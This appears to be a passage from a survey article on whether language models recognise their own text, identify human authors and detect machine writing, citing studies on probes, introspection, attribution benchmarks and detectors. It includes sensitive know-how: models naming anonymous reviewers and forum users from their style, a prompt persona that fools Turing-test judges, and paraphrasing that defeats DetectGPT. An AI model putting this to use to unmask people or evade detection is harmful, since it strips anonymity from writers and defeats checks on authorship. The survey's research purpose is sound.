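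Some apparent recognition relied on cues other than the writing. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to messages by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results substantially. In a better controlled test of 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in fixed conversations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, detected the replacements with an AUC of 0.80. But when the researchers only asked models to continue such a conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

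### The label on a message

A chat model has a simpler clue about who wrote what, because the chat format labels every message as coming from the user, the assistant or the system (the developer's instructions). Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this clue in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* by giving 25 open models the same text under each label. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version differed clearly from those for the other two. Seven of these 13 also answered that they had written only the assistant version. None of the other 12 models did so.

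In Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of answering "you" was 0.77 under the assistant label and at most 0.07 under the other labels. The team replaced the assistant message's values along just eight directions in each layer with those a user message would have had. This reduced the rate of "you" answers to 0.07 or less in all six models they edited, and the models could still do arithmetic and report what the message contained.

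The models had not necessarily written any of these texts, so the experiment measures whether a model recognises its assigned role, not its own writing. Role recognition also can't explain how models detect prefills, because a prefill and a genuine answer have the same label. But the experiment does show that a model's seemingly correct "I wrote that" in an ordinary conversation can be based on the role label. Six models distinguished the roles internally but didn't use that distinction to answer, so even on this easy version of the question, a model can have implicit recognition without explicit recognition.

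### Recognising the Assistant

Without a label or the original request, a model can judge a text's authorship only from the text itself. In G.'s summary test, the tuned Llama 3.1 70B answered "Me" almost as readily for its base model's summaries as for its own, so it was apparently recognising text that the Assistant, its default character, might have written.

Low entropy alone doesn't produce a "Me". The model had memorised famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, so its entropy on them was very low, but it almost never labelled them "Me". This is strong evidence that the model doesn't simply label all easily predicted text "Me". It might still do so with unfamiliar text, since it may have rejected the famous passages because it could identify their authors.

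G. next had the model write summaries of 30 articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then judged the summaries as each of these characters and as the Assistant. As the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries, but only 0.05 for the pirate's. This probability tended to be lower for characters whose activations were further from the Assistant's (a correlation of −0.88) and for those with a larger entropy gap, which is the Assistant's entropy on a character's text minus the character's own (−0.81). The two measures had a correlation of 0.66 with each other.

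Every character claimed its own summaries more readily than any other character did, but other judgements could be lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. A rule based on how similar two characters are would give the same answer in both directions. For the most distinctive characters, a different measure predicted the claims better:

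advantage = H_Assistant(text) − H_character(text)

where each H is the model's average entropy on the text while playing that part. If the Assistant's entropy on a summary is 1.5 nats and the dragon's is 0.9, the advantage is 0.6 nats, and the dragon should tend to claim the text, whoever wrote it. When G. put other characters in the Assistant's place in this formula, few worked as well. The Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

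G. suggests that the model compares the hypothesis that its current character wrote the text with the hypothesis that the Assistant did. These correlations come from a single model and don't establish that mechanism. A steering experiment adds some causal evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Pushing activations towards low entropy made the model claim nearly every summary, and pushing them towards high entropy made it reject nearly every one. Like steering along the authorship direction in Llama 3 8B, this changed how often the model claimed a text without making it more accurate. The push also worked on the tokens before the summary, whereas pushing only the summary's own tokens made the model claim fewer summaries in either direction.

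The steering result need not conflict with the prefill experiment, where the verdict did not depend on the patterns for entropy and surprise, because the tasks differ. A model checking its own answer for a prefill can compare it with the request it has just read, but a model judging an isolated summary has no stored plan and may have to rely more on how predictable the text is.

Models' descriptions of their own behaviour are similarly generic. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models were given the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched it slightly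 better, at 0.35. The 12 models tested included versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which were no better at identifying the tendencies that set them apart. A model can use general information about assistants to answer many questions about itself correctly, including some about its writing, without any information specific to itself.

### Reading authorship from activations

One can also skip the model's answer and train a separate program on its activations. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four models summarise 8,192 BBC articles in a sentence or two. They ran each model's summaries and the BBC's own through that model, averaged the activations in one layer over the tokens, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. For comparison, they ranked the same summaries by perplexity. The table shows the AUC for each method, with and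 without the article and instructions in front of the summary:

| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

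With the prompt, perplexity alone could nearly separate the two groups of summaries, because a model's own summary of a given article is easy for it to predict. Without the prompt, perplexity did no better than chance for the Llama models. It was misleading for Ministral because the BBC's summaries were usually more predictable than the model's own, possibly because Ministral had trained on some of them. The activations still separated the two groups almost perfectly. In Ackerman and Panickssery's test on single BBC summaries, answers from Llama 3 8B, a similar model, reached only 61% on a comparable measure. Such models therefore contain the information in a simple form, but most of it is missing from their answers.

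However, the term "self-recognition" overstates this result. The classifier learned from labelled examples and only had to separate a model's writing from that of BBC journalists, so it may have learned to detect machine summaries in general, or the BBC's house style. Topic is an unlikely explanation, because classifiers trained on one area of news also worked on others. A stronger test would use the same activations to separate a model's summaries from those of similar models, which Llama 3 8B could hardly do when asked.

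### From an internal signal to a spoken answer

Research on introspection offers some clues about why a signal inside a model might not reach its answer. Researchers add a concept's activation pattern to the model's own activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything. These experiments don't test authorship, but because the researchers know which concept they added, they can check whether the model reports it.

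In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts such as cats and death into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the start of a conversation, then stopped injecting them and asked the model about the injection. The injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the team converted each layer's activations into word probabilities, "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. With a document in the prompt about how a model might detect injections, the final probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The same document made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate.

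A "yes" can also be weak evidence of recognition. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that two large open models often noticed an injection without identifying the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. At many layers, an injection made the model just as likely to say that another model had received one. Even at a layer where the effect was more robust, the model reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials. A model that disowns a prefill may similarly have noticed only that something was odd. However, the forced-word experiment with Claude suggests a more specific check, since adding the pattern for the forced word had more effect than adding an unrelated one.

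The ability to report injections also seems to arise later in training than the entropy effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests public versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 from successive training stages. After supervised tuning, the model reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was none. After DPO, it reported one 9.8 points more often when there was one. Applying DPO directly to the base model also helped, but further supervised training on only the preferred responses didn't, so the contrast between better and worse responses appears to matter. In the closely related Olmo 3, supervised tuning was enough to lower entropy on the model's own text. Models may likewise learn to react to their own writing before they learn to report that they wrote it, but confirming this would require testing both abilities on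 the same versions of one model.

Other parts of post-training may suppress such reports. Tuned models often learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusals from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. If a similar tendency affects answers about authorship, some models that answer "no" to "Did you write this?" may have more information than their answers suggest.

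## Judging which person wrote a text

As with self-recognition, a model can contain useful information about who wrote a text and still answer questions about it badly. These questions come in three forms. In authorship verification, the judge decides whether the same person wrote two texts. In authorship attribution, the judge picks the author of a text from a list of candidates, usually with samples of their writing. In open identification, the judge has to name the author without a list, so guessing almost never works.

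In all three tasks, a judge can mistake topic for style. Suppose Anna posts about baking and Ben about motorcycles, and an anonymous post about sourdough appears. A judge who attributes it to Anna will probably be right without knowing anything about how she writes. This method fails if Ben takes up baking. A judge of style would notice that Anna writes "tbh" and leaves out capital letters, whatever her subject. A fair test of style therefore compares posts by Anna and Ben on the same subject, or Anna's posts on different subjects.

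There are four main ways to use a language model as the judge:

| Method | What the researcher does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Asks who wrote the post, or whether one person wrote both posts | A model that knows the author or can compare styles unaided |
| Asking with references | Adds a sample or description of each candidate's writing | Some text by each candidate |
| Comparing probabilities | Measures how predictable the post is after each candidate's sample | Some text by each candidate, and access to the model's probabilities |
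| Training on authorship | Tunes the model on pairs labelled "same author" or "different authors" | Thousands of labelled pairs |

### Asking with and without samples

In 2024, Baixiang Huang, Canyu Chen and Kai Shu tested models on Enron emails and blog posts. They gave the model a writing sample from each candidate and prompted it to focus on linguistic features, which they called linguistically informed prompting. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) reports that with this method GPT-4 reached a weighted F1 score of 84.45%, compared with 30.56% for GPT-3.5 and 10.56% for an open Mistral model. Older methods scored between 11% and 30%. It is unclear from the summary whether these scores come from the emails or the blog posts.

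Habib and colleagues tested three open tuned models, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, on blog posts. When they gave the models only a list of candidate labels, accuracy was 30% to 43% with three candidates and 3% to 8% with 15, about what guessing would achieve. The labels were anonymous identifiers, so no judge could have done better. The result doesn't apply to labels such as "Joyce Carol Oates", which a model may associate with text in its training data.

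The team then added one writing sample for each of ten candidates. Qwen's accuracy reached 43.3%, while Mixtral's was at most 16.6% on the same posts. Replacing the samples with descriptions of each author's style cut the average length from 456 tokens to 100, and the best accuracy was then 33.3%. Linguistically informed prompts were not consistently better than simpler ones.

A method that didn't ask a language model for a verdict scored highest, at 56.6%. It used a program called LISA to rate each text on 768 traits, such as whether the author uses simple language, and compared the ratings. But each of these tests had only 30 posts, so the three best scores correspond to 13, 10 and 17 correct answers. The researchers also got the 17 after trying several settings on the same posts. LISA first narrowed the list to two candidates, which included the true author for 17 posts, and the best settings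 then chose correctly for all 17. That second step is unlikely to be as accurate on new posts. Without it, LISA got 11 posts right, fewer than Qwen with samples.

### Comparing probabilities

One older approach trains a separate language model on each candidate's writing and picks the candidate whose model assigns the disputed text the highest probability, which requires a lot of text from every candidate. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, avoid this requirement by using a single model and one example at a time.

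To compare a known text t₁ with a disputed text t₂, the method works as follows:

1. Ask a tuned model to rewrite both texts in a neutral style, giving N(t₁) and N(t₂).
2. Build a prompt containing N(t₁), then t₁ as an example of a styled version, then N(t₂).
3. Have a base model compute the probability of t₂ as the next styled version.

The score is

OSST(t₂ | t₁) = log P(t₂ | N(t₂); t₁, N(t₁))

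averaged over the tokens of t₂. Suppose the disputed post is "needs more salt tbh" and its neutral version is "The bread needs more salt." The neutral version already supplies the content, so what remains to predict is mainly the missing words, the lower case and the "tbh". An example in which Anna turned "The bus was late" into "bus was late tbh" makes these easier to predict, even though it is about a bus.

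For attribution, the method averages the scores over each candidate's known texts and picks the highest. If the score is −1.6 after Anna's samples and −2.1 after Ben's, it picks Anna. Verification is harder because some texts are easy to predict whatever example precedes them, so the scores of different texts aren't comparable. The best version of the method therefore also scores t₂ after ten texts from the training set, called anchors, and subtracts the highest of these scores:

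normalised score = OSST(t₂ | t₁) − max OSST(t₂ | anchor)

If Anna's text gives −1.6 and the best anchor gives −1.8, the result is 0.2. The method then swaps the two texts, repeats the calculation, averages the two results and outputs "same author" if the average exceeds a threshold.

The researchers compared this with two prompting methods, PromptAV and linguistically informed prompting, and with programs such as STAR, which had trained on labelled authorship data. These are average F1 scores over 11 verification tests:

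| Method | Parameters | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities with anchors | 24 billion | 74.9 |
| Probabilities with anchors | 8 billion | 71.9 |
| Probabilities with anchors | 1 billion | 67.4 |
| STAR | – | 70.2 |
| PromptAV | 24 billion | 57.3 |
| Linguistically informed prompting | 24 billion | 30.1 |

Even the smallest model did better with the probability method than a much larger one did with prompts. This suggests that models capture more about style than their prompted answers reflect, but the comparison somewhat favours the probability method. That method used 2,000 labelled examples to set its threshold and took its anchors from the same kind of data as the test, whereas the prompted models had to set their own threshold for a "yes".

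An 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified 71%, 70% and 89% of authors in three collections of fiction, compared with 57%, 63% and 76% for STAR. On a noisy collection of company emails, the Llama model identified only 21%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Neutral rewriting reduces the influence of topic but may not remove it. In the 2024 edition of a test of Reddit posts, the 24-billion-parameter model's F1 fell from 84.4% on the easiest set to 68.7% on the hardest, which controls for topic. Miralles-González and colleagues also cite research suggesting that style and content can't be fully separated. They used base models for scoring and did not compare them with tuned versions. A tuned scorer could plausibly do worse, because tuning shifts a model's predictions towards an assistant's prose.

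### Ranking authors and checking pairs

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*, compared base and tuned versions of the same models using their activations rather than their answers to questions. The benchmark contains 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. They ran each document through a model, averaged the last layer's activations into one vector, and measured how similar the vectors were. One test ranked 21,808 candidate documents by similarity to each query and counted how often a text by the same author appeared in the top five. The other measured how well similarity separated same-author pairs from other pairs.

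| Model | Base: match in top five (%) | Tuned: match in top five (%) | Base: AUC for pairs | Tuned: AUC for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 25.1 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 24.7 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.0 | 19.7 | 0.960 | 0.958 |

Tuning made hardly any difference. Ranking became slightly worse in all three models, and pair-checking changed by at most 0.002. Any authorship information in these vectors came almost entirely from pretraining. The comparison did not test whether tuning helps a model use that information in an answer.

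Different kinds of model also did best on each test. The 560-million-parameter multilingual-e5-large, which was built to produce text vectors, was the best at ranking, with a match in the top five for 25.8% of queries. Its AUC for checking pairs was 0.920, well below the tuned Llama 3.1's 0.968. One reason may be that ranking only compares scores for the same query, while checking pairs needs one threshold that works for every pair.

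An AUC of 0.968 is compatible with a 25% success rate. If a matching text scores higher than 96.8% of the 21,808 candidates, about 700 still rank above it. Many pairs are also easy to reject. If the test set has the same mix of languages as the whole benchmark, about 87% of randomly chosen pairs are in two different languages, and a model can reject them without knowing anything about style.

Topic probably helps with ranking too. A program that only compares short sequences of characters found a match for 19.7% of queries, the same share as the tuned Qwen3. The best models succeeded on 84% of research papers but only 9% of media reviews, perhaps because researchers keep returning to the same subject and vocabulary. Longer texts were also easier to match. Llama 3.1's base version found a match for 13.5% of texts of up to ten tokens and 54.3% of those with more than 500.

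### Training on authorship

In *GerAV*, Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) built a German benchmark for authorship verification with over 400,000 pairs of Twitter and Reddit posts, half of which were same-author pairs. Kiefer and colleagues asked four open tuned models whether one person had written both posts. The best, Llama 3.2, had an average F1 of 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 that a program would score on balanced data by always answering "yes". Qwen2.5 scored 0.04, so it recognised at most about 4% of the same-author pairs.

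The team then trained the models on labelled pairs, adjusting a small set of added parameters. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trained on a mixture of all the sources, averaged 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the best existing method. No author appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model had learned to compare two pieces of writing rather than recognise particular people. This training produced a much larger change than general instruction tuning did in AuthBench's vectors, though the two studies measured different things. Kiefer and colleagues started from tuned models and did not test base versions.

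On a sample of 480 pairs, the trained Gemma also beat GPT-5, by 0.08 in F1 but only 0.03 in accuracy. GPT-5 therefore seems to have scored lower partly because it answered "yes" too rarely. Instructing it to analyse linguistic features before answering made its results worse.

The training needed a fair amount of data. F1 was 0.71 with 5,000 pairs but 0.52 with 2,500, which is worse than always answering "yes". It also transferred poorly between languages. A Gemma model trained on English tweets scored 0.70 on German ones, while one trained on an equal number of German tweets scored 0.82.

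The researchers tested whether the methods relied on topic by comparing Reddit pairs from the same subject area with pairs from different areas. Average F1 across methods was 0.06 lower when the areas differed, so the methods used topic to some extent, but most of their performance did not depend on it. Text length had a stronger effect, and several methods that struggled with 25-word posts were almost perfect at 900 words.

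### Naming an author without a list

The largest test of open identification comes from Desai and colleagues, who used the same kind of prompt as in their study of which AI wrote a text. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had co-chaired the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2020 and had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 people. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had ever been public. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of names. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%.

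Fable also named the reviewer for 78% of recent reviews from the *Nature* journals and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. It was right 69% of the time for Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of the time for users with no earlier activity there. Similarly, it named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by writers without a profile.

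The models could partly predict which people they would recognise. The researchers gave each model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. For Reddit accounts, Opus's ratings distinguished those it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for posting activity. On the public texts, Fable was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%. Simply guessing well-known names could also inflate a model's accuracy, but its confident answers would then often be wrong.

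Longer reasoning helped Fable most with Reddit users it rated a little familiar, for whom accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. It named about 90% of very familiar users whether it reasoned briefly or at length. Success at open identification doesn't show that Fable is equally good at comparing two strangers' writing, which the smaller models that failed at verification had to do. In open identification, Fable can connect a text with someone whose writing it has already encountered.

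### Style, memory and facts

A model can name a text's author in at least three ways. It can remember the text itself, infer the author from facts in it, or recognise the style from memory of the author's other writing.

The private reviews are strong evidence because unpublished texts rule out the first way. Several journalists and bloggers have run similar tests on a smaller scale. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper says Claude Opus 4.7 named her each time she gave it unpublished passages, including 125 words from a draft column about a Ukrainian television series, a school progress report and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. She got the same answer for the column through the programming interface, and so did a friend on his own computer, so her account details can't explain it.

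Other reported tests vary in how much they rule out explanations besides writing style. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers repeated the test with part of his 2019 book, which could have been in Claude's training data. Megan McArdle, quoted in FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), used an unpublished novel and a eulogy for her mother. Claude needed 1,132 words of the novel to identify McArdle. It also identified her from the eulogy, although she had removed some of the more specific biographical details.

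The method can also work for little-known people. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as a very minor internet personality. Claude denied knowing who he was but reliably named him from his writing. Stevens also had Claude identify another blogger from a long excerpt of a published post, but much shorter excerpts didn't work. In one test by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 could identify 197 Reddit accounts, including 31 it had not rated as familiar.

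Claude couldn't identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. Given messages that one friend had written in a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. Piper thinks that friends pick up one another's writing habits. One of her readers suggested instead that Claude names Piper readily because she is known for asking models to guess authors. Counting how often Claude names her for writers who have no connection to her would help decide between the two explanations.

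Facts in a text can identify its author even without stylistic clues. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts identifying details from a person's writing, searches for people who match them, and reasons about the best candidates. A related agent with internet access re-identified users of Hacker News. Models also use such clues without searching. In *Ask an LLM*, Mark Carrigan describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 an unpublished page, and the model pointed to a citation of the sociologist Margaret Archer and to her terminology. In the recent public reviews that Desai and colleagues collected, Fable named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the rest.

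The same team tried to measure how much a paper's topic reveals about who wrote it. They gave Opus 5.5 information about 34 new papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers who work on each paper's problem. Given five keywords, the model named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. Given the title and abstract, it did so in 53%, and when it was given the full text and asked directly who wrote it, in 76%. The increase can't all be due to style, since the full text also contains more facts, such as the datasets and earlier papers the authors chose to use.

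Paraphrasing shows more clearly how much style contributes. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. On private reviews contributed by six people, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% for both Opus and Argon, which suggests that much of the evidence must have been in the wording. On papers, Opus's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, as one would expect if content identifies most of their authors. Rewriting might work better if it targeted the clues that models use to identify authors. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) does this by turning a model's reasons for naming an author into instructions for rewriting the text.

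A model's explanation does not reliably show which clues it used. Piper found some of the reasons absurd, such as the claim that people in her social circle famously love a certain 1940s film. When Argon used web search to check explanations for the conference reviews, it marked 95.9% of the factual claims it assessed as supported. But even a true claim about a reviewer may not be what led the model to the name.

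### Imitating a particular person

If a model can recognise a person's style, it may also be able to write in it. Forensic linguists already deal with human imitators. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife in 2012, he sent emails in her name for almost three years and copied her frequent use of semicolons. Linguists noticed that he used them in a different grammatical role than she did.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested whether GPT-4o could imitate a person's writing well enough to pass authorship verification. They gave it samples of the person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite someone else's text in that style. Six verification methods then compared the result with the person's real writing and produced a log-likelihood ratio, where a positive value favours the same author and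 a negative one a different author. Most of the values were negative. Elaborate prompts, including one that made the model draft several plans and vote on them, worked no better than a single sentence of instructions. One of the six methods, AdHominem, often gave values near zero, which favour neither conclusion.

Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. On emails, the rejection rate of the method LUAR was 69% higher for imitations. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the real authors' texts, and they suspect that some methods were partly detecting machine-written text. A method that does this may reject an imitation without identifying what distinguishes the supposed author's style.

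Claude Opus 5.5 had some success at imitating forum users when it judged the imitations itself. Desai and colleagues gave it only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it in a separate prompt who had written each one. For 45% of 166 users whom it rated as familiar and could identify from their real comments, it named the intended user at least once. It never did so for 149 users whom it neither rated as familiar nor could identify. A model that judges its own imitations may be recognising the same idea of the person that it used to write them, so these results don't show that the comments would pass a forensic test.

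## Judging whether a text or situation is what it appears to be

A text is authentic if it really has the origin it appears to have, whether or not its content is true. An imitation becomes a forgery when someone passes it off as the real thing. The emails that Jamie Starbuck sent in his dead wife's name would have been forgeries even if every statement in them had been correct. Checking facts therefore can't settle whether a text is authentic, though a mistake that the supposed author would never make can reveal a forgery.

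Authenticity also depends on how someone presents a text. A chatbot's paragraph about the French Revolution is authentic in a chat window but not when a student submits it as their own work. Judging authenticity can be harder than ordinary attribution, because most writers in attribution tests weren't trying to hide their identity, while a forger copies the features that a judge is likely to trust.

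### The inverted Turing test

In a Turing test, a person exchanges messages with a hidden witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In an inverted Turing test, a machine makes that decision. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) ran an inverted test in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, using 500 transcripts from earlier ordinary Turing tests. Half of the witnesses were people. The others were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966 included to check that judges could recognise an obvious machine. The GPT witnesses had various prompts telling them how to reply.

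GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then judged each transcript separately, giving a verdict, a confidence level and a reason. A group of 109 students did the same for 50 transcripts each. The original interrogators, who had chosen their own questions, were right 64.8% of the time, the students 48.6%, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%.

Both models and the students judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did real people. GPT-4 judged this witness to be human 70.9% of the time and real people 34.8% of the time, while the students' figures were 78% and 58.2%. However, both models correctly identified ELIZA every time.

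Rathi and colleagues describe the judges' accuracy as below chance overall. The students scored so close to 50% that they may in effect have been guessing, but the two models scored much too low for guessing to explain their results.

### How a judge can do worse than guessing

When half of the witnesses are people, a judge's accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of people called human − share of machines called human)

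A judge that guesses, or always gives the same answer, calls people and machines human at the same rate and scores 50%. To score well below 50%, a judge has to call machines human more often than it calls people human, which means it can partly tell the two groups apart but draws the wrong conclusion. GPT-4 called about 62% of the machines human, compared with 34.8% of the people.

Reversing every verdict would have raised GPT-4's accuracy to 63.6% and GPT-3.5's to 68.6%, about as good as the interrogators' or better. The models therefore detected real differences between people and machines, but counted signs of a machine as signs of a person. The researchers suggest that the models lack representations fine enough to distinguish their own output from the human text they were trained on. That could explain accuracy near chance, but not scores this far below 50%.

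The judges' reasons suggest which cues misled them. All three often called a witness human because its replies were plausible or its tone was informal. A language model can easily produce both if prompted to, while a real person may answer a stranger's questions stiffly or oddly.

GPT-4 did better when it judged 50 transcripts in one long conversation, with its earlier verdicts still in view. It got 58% right without being told which verdicts were correct. The researchers say this matches the human readers' 58.2%, but that figure appears to be the readers' accuracy on human witnesses only. With just 50 transcripts, GPT-4 could also have scored 58% by guessing.

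### A replication with GPT-4o

Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with GPT-4o as both judge and main machine witness. They recruited interrogators and readers from the same group of students, which they had not done the first time. The table compares how often judges called each kind of witness human, in percent:

| Judge | Real people | Best GPT witness | ELIZA | Overall accuracy |
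|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student readers, 2024 | 58.2 | 78 | 15 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 34.8 | 70.9 | 0 | 36.4 |
| Student readers, 2025 | 73 | 84 | 12 | 60 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 92 | 95 | 16 | 49 |

GPT-4o could tell people from machines slightly better than chance, but its accuracy was only 49% because it was far too ready to answer "human". It gave that answer for 81% of the witnesses, although this time 395 of the 616 conversations were with machines. It recognised 92% of the people and 25% of the machines, an average of 58.5%, compared with 63% for the student readers. A judge that always answered "AI" would have been right 64% of the time, as often as the interrogators were.

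The best machine witness still seemed more human than real people did. This witness was GPT-4o, prompted to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. Judges often cited an informal tone as a reason to answer "human" and perfect grammar as a reason to answer "AI", and GPT-4o did so even more than the students. When the model was prompted only to persuade the interrogator that it was human, readers called it human just 30% of the time. These cues work reasonably well against an ordinary chatbot, but they are misleading when someone has prompted the chatbot to imitate them.

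Both judges are now old models. By late 2026, the best models could name the lab behind nearly every text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so they know far more about how chatbots write than the two judges did. But the texts in that test weren't written to pass as human, so the result doesn't show how well these models would judge an AI witness posing as human.

### Detectors that use probabilities

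A detector can also use a language model's probabilities without prompting the model for a judgement. The simplest method flags text with low perplexity, but human text can have low perplexity too. More advanced detectors therefore compare a text's probability with the probability expected for a text of that kind.

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the comparison by changing the text slightly. A second model replaces a few words to produce many variants x̃ of the text x. The score is

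d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

and a high score suggests a machine. In the full method, the score is also divided by the standard deviation of the variants' log probabilities.

Suppose a chatbot's message has a log probability of −20 and its variants average −26. The score is the difference, 6, which is high because almost any change made the message less probable. A person's message might have a log probability of −31 and its variants an average of −32, for a score of 1. People choose words for reasons other than probability, so a change to their text is more likely to replace an unusual word with a more common one. This measure is called curvature, because a machine's text tends to lie near a local peak of probability.

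Binoculars, introduced by Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues in 2024, uses two similar language models instead of variants. Its score is the ratio

B(x) = [−(1/N) Σ_i log p₁(x_i)] / [−(1/N) Σ_i Σ_v p₁(v) log p₂(v)]

where i runs over the N tokens of the text, v runs over the whole vocabulary at each position, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities given the preceding text. The top line is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, or how surprising its tokens were to the first model. The bottom line is how surprising tokens picked by the first model would be to the second, on average. A low ratio suggests a machine.

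A chatbot's story about a beekeeper on Mars is full of unusual words, so the numerator of its Binoculars ratio might be 2.0, compared with 1.8 for a person's email about a meeting. A detector based on perplexity alone would rate the email as more machine-like. But almost anything could come next after the story's odd opening, so its denominator might be 2.7, compared with 1.7 for the email. The ratios are then 0.74 for the story and 1.06 for the email, and the lower ratio correctly marks the story as more machine-like. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in their tests, with a false positive rate of 0.01%.

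### Why a formula can beat a direct question

Rathi and colleagues also tried two such measures on their 500 transcripts, using a language model with only 125 million parameters. The average log probability of the witness's words classified 62% of the transcripts correctly, and curvature classified 69%. GPT-4, a much larger model, was correct only 36.4% of the time when asked to judge.

A formula has the advantage of adding up small differences over every token, whereas a model that has to answer in words tends to rely on a few noticeable features. The formula also doesn't depend on assumptions about how people and machines write, such as the belief that people write informally, because the researcher decides which scores count as "machine".

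The comparison still somewhat favours the formulas, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used to measure accuracy, while GPT-4 had no such help. Reversing GPT-3.5's verdicts would have given 68.6%, almost the same as curvature, so much of the difference comes from knowing which verdict the evidence supports.

The best GPT-4 witness's disguise also worked against the log-probability method, which classified only 47.2% of its transcripts correctly because the witness used words about as improbable as a person's. Curvature was higher on average for every kind of machine than for people, but it varied so much between transcripts that many were still misclassified. The curvature method was 69% accurate, so a website using it to remove bots would also remove many real users.

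### Paraphrase, non-native writers and experienced readers

Paraphrasing weakens these detectors because the new wording no longer lies near a peak in the original model's probability. In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model and used it to rewrite machine-generated text. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the text before paraphrasing and 4.6% after, at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

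Detectors can also wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers as AI-generated, because people writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which are easy to predict. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to about 12%.

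Those detectors are old, and newer ones may well do better. A ratio like the one Binoculars uses helps when the subject makes a text predictable, because the denominator falls along with the numerator. It helps less when a writer keeps choosing more common words than the model expects, because only the numerator falls.

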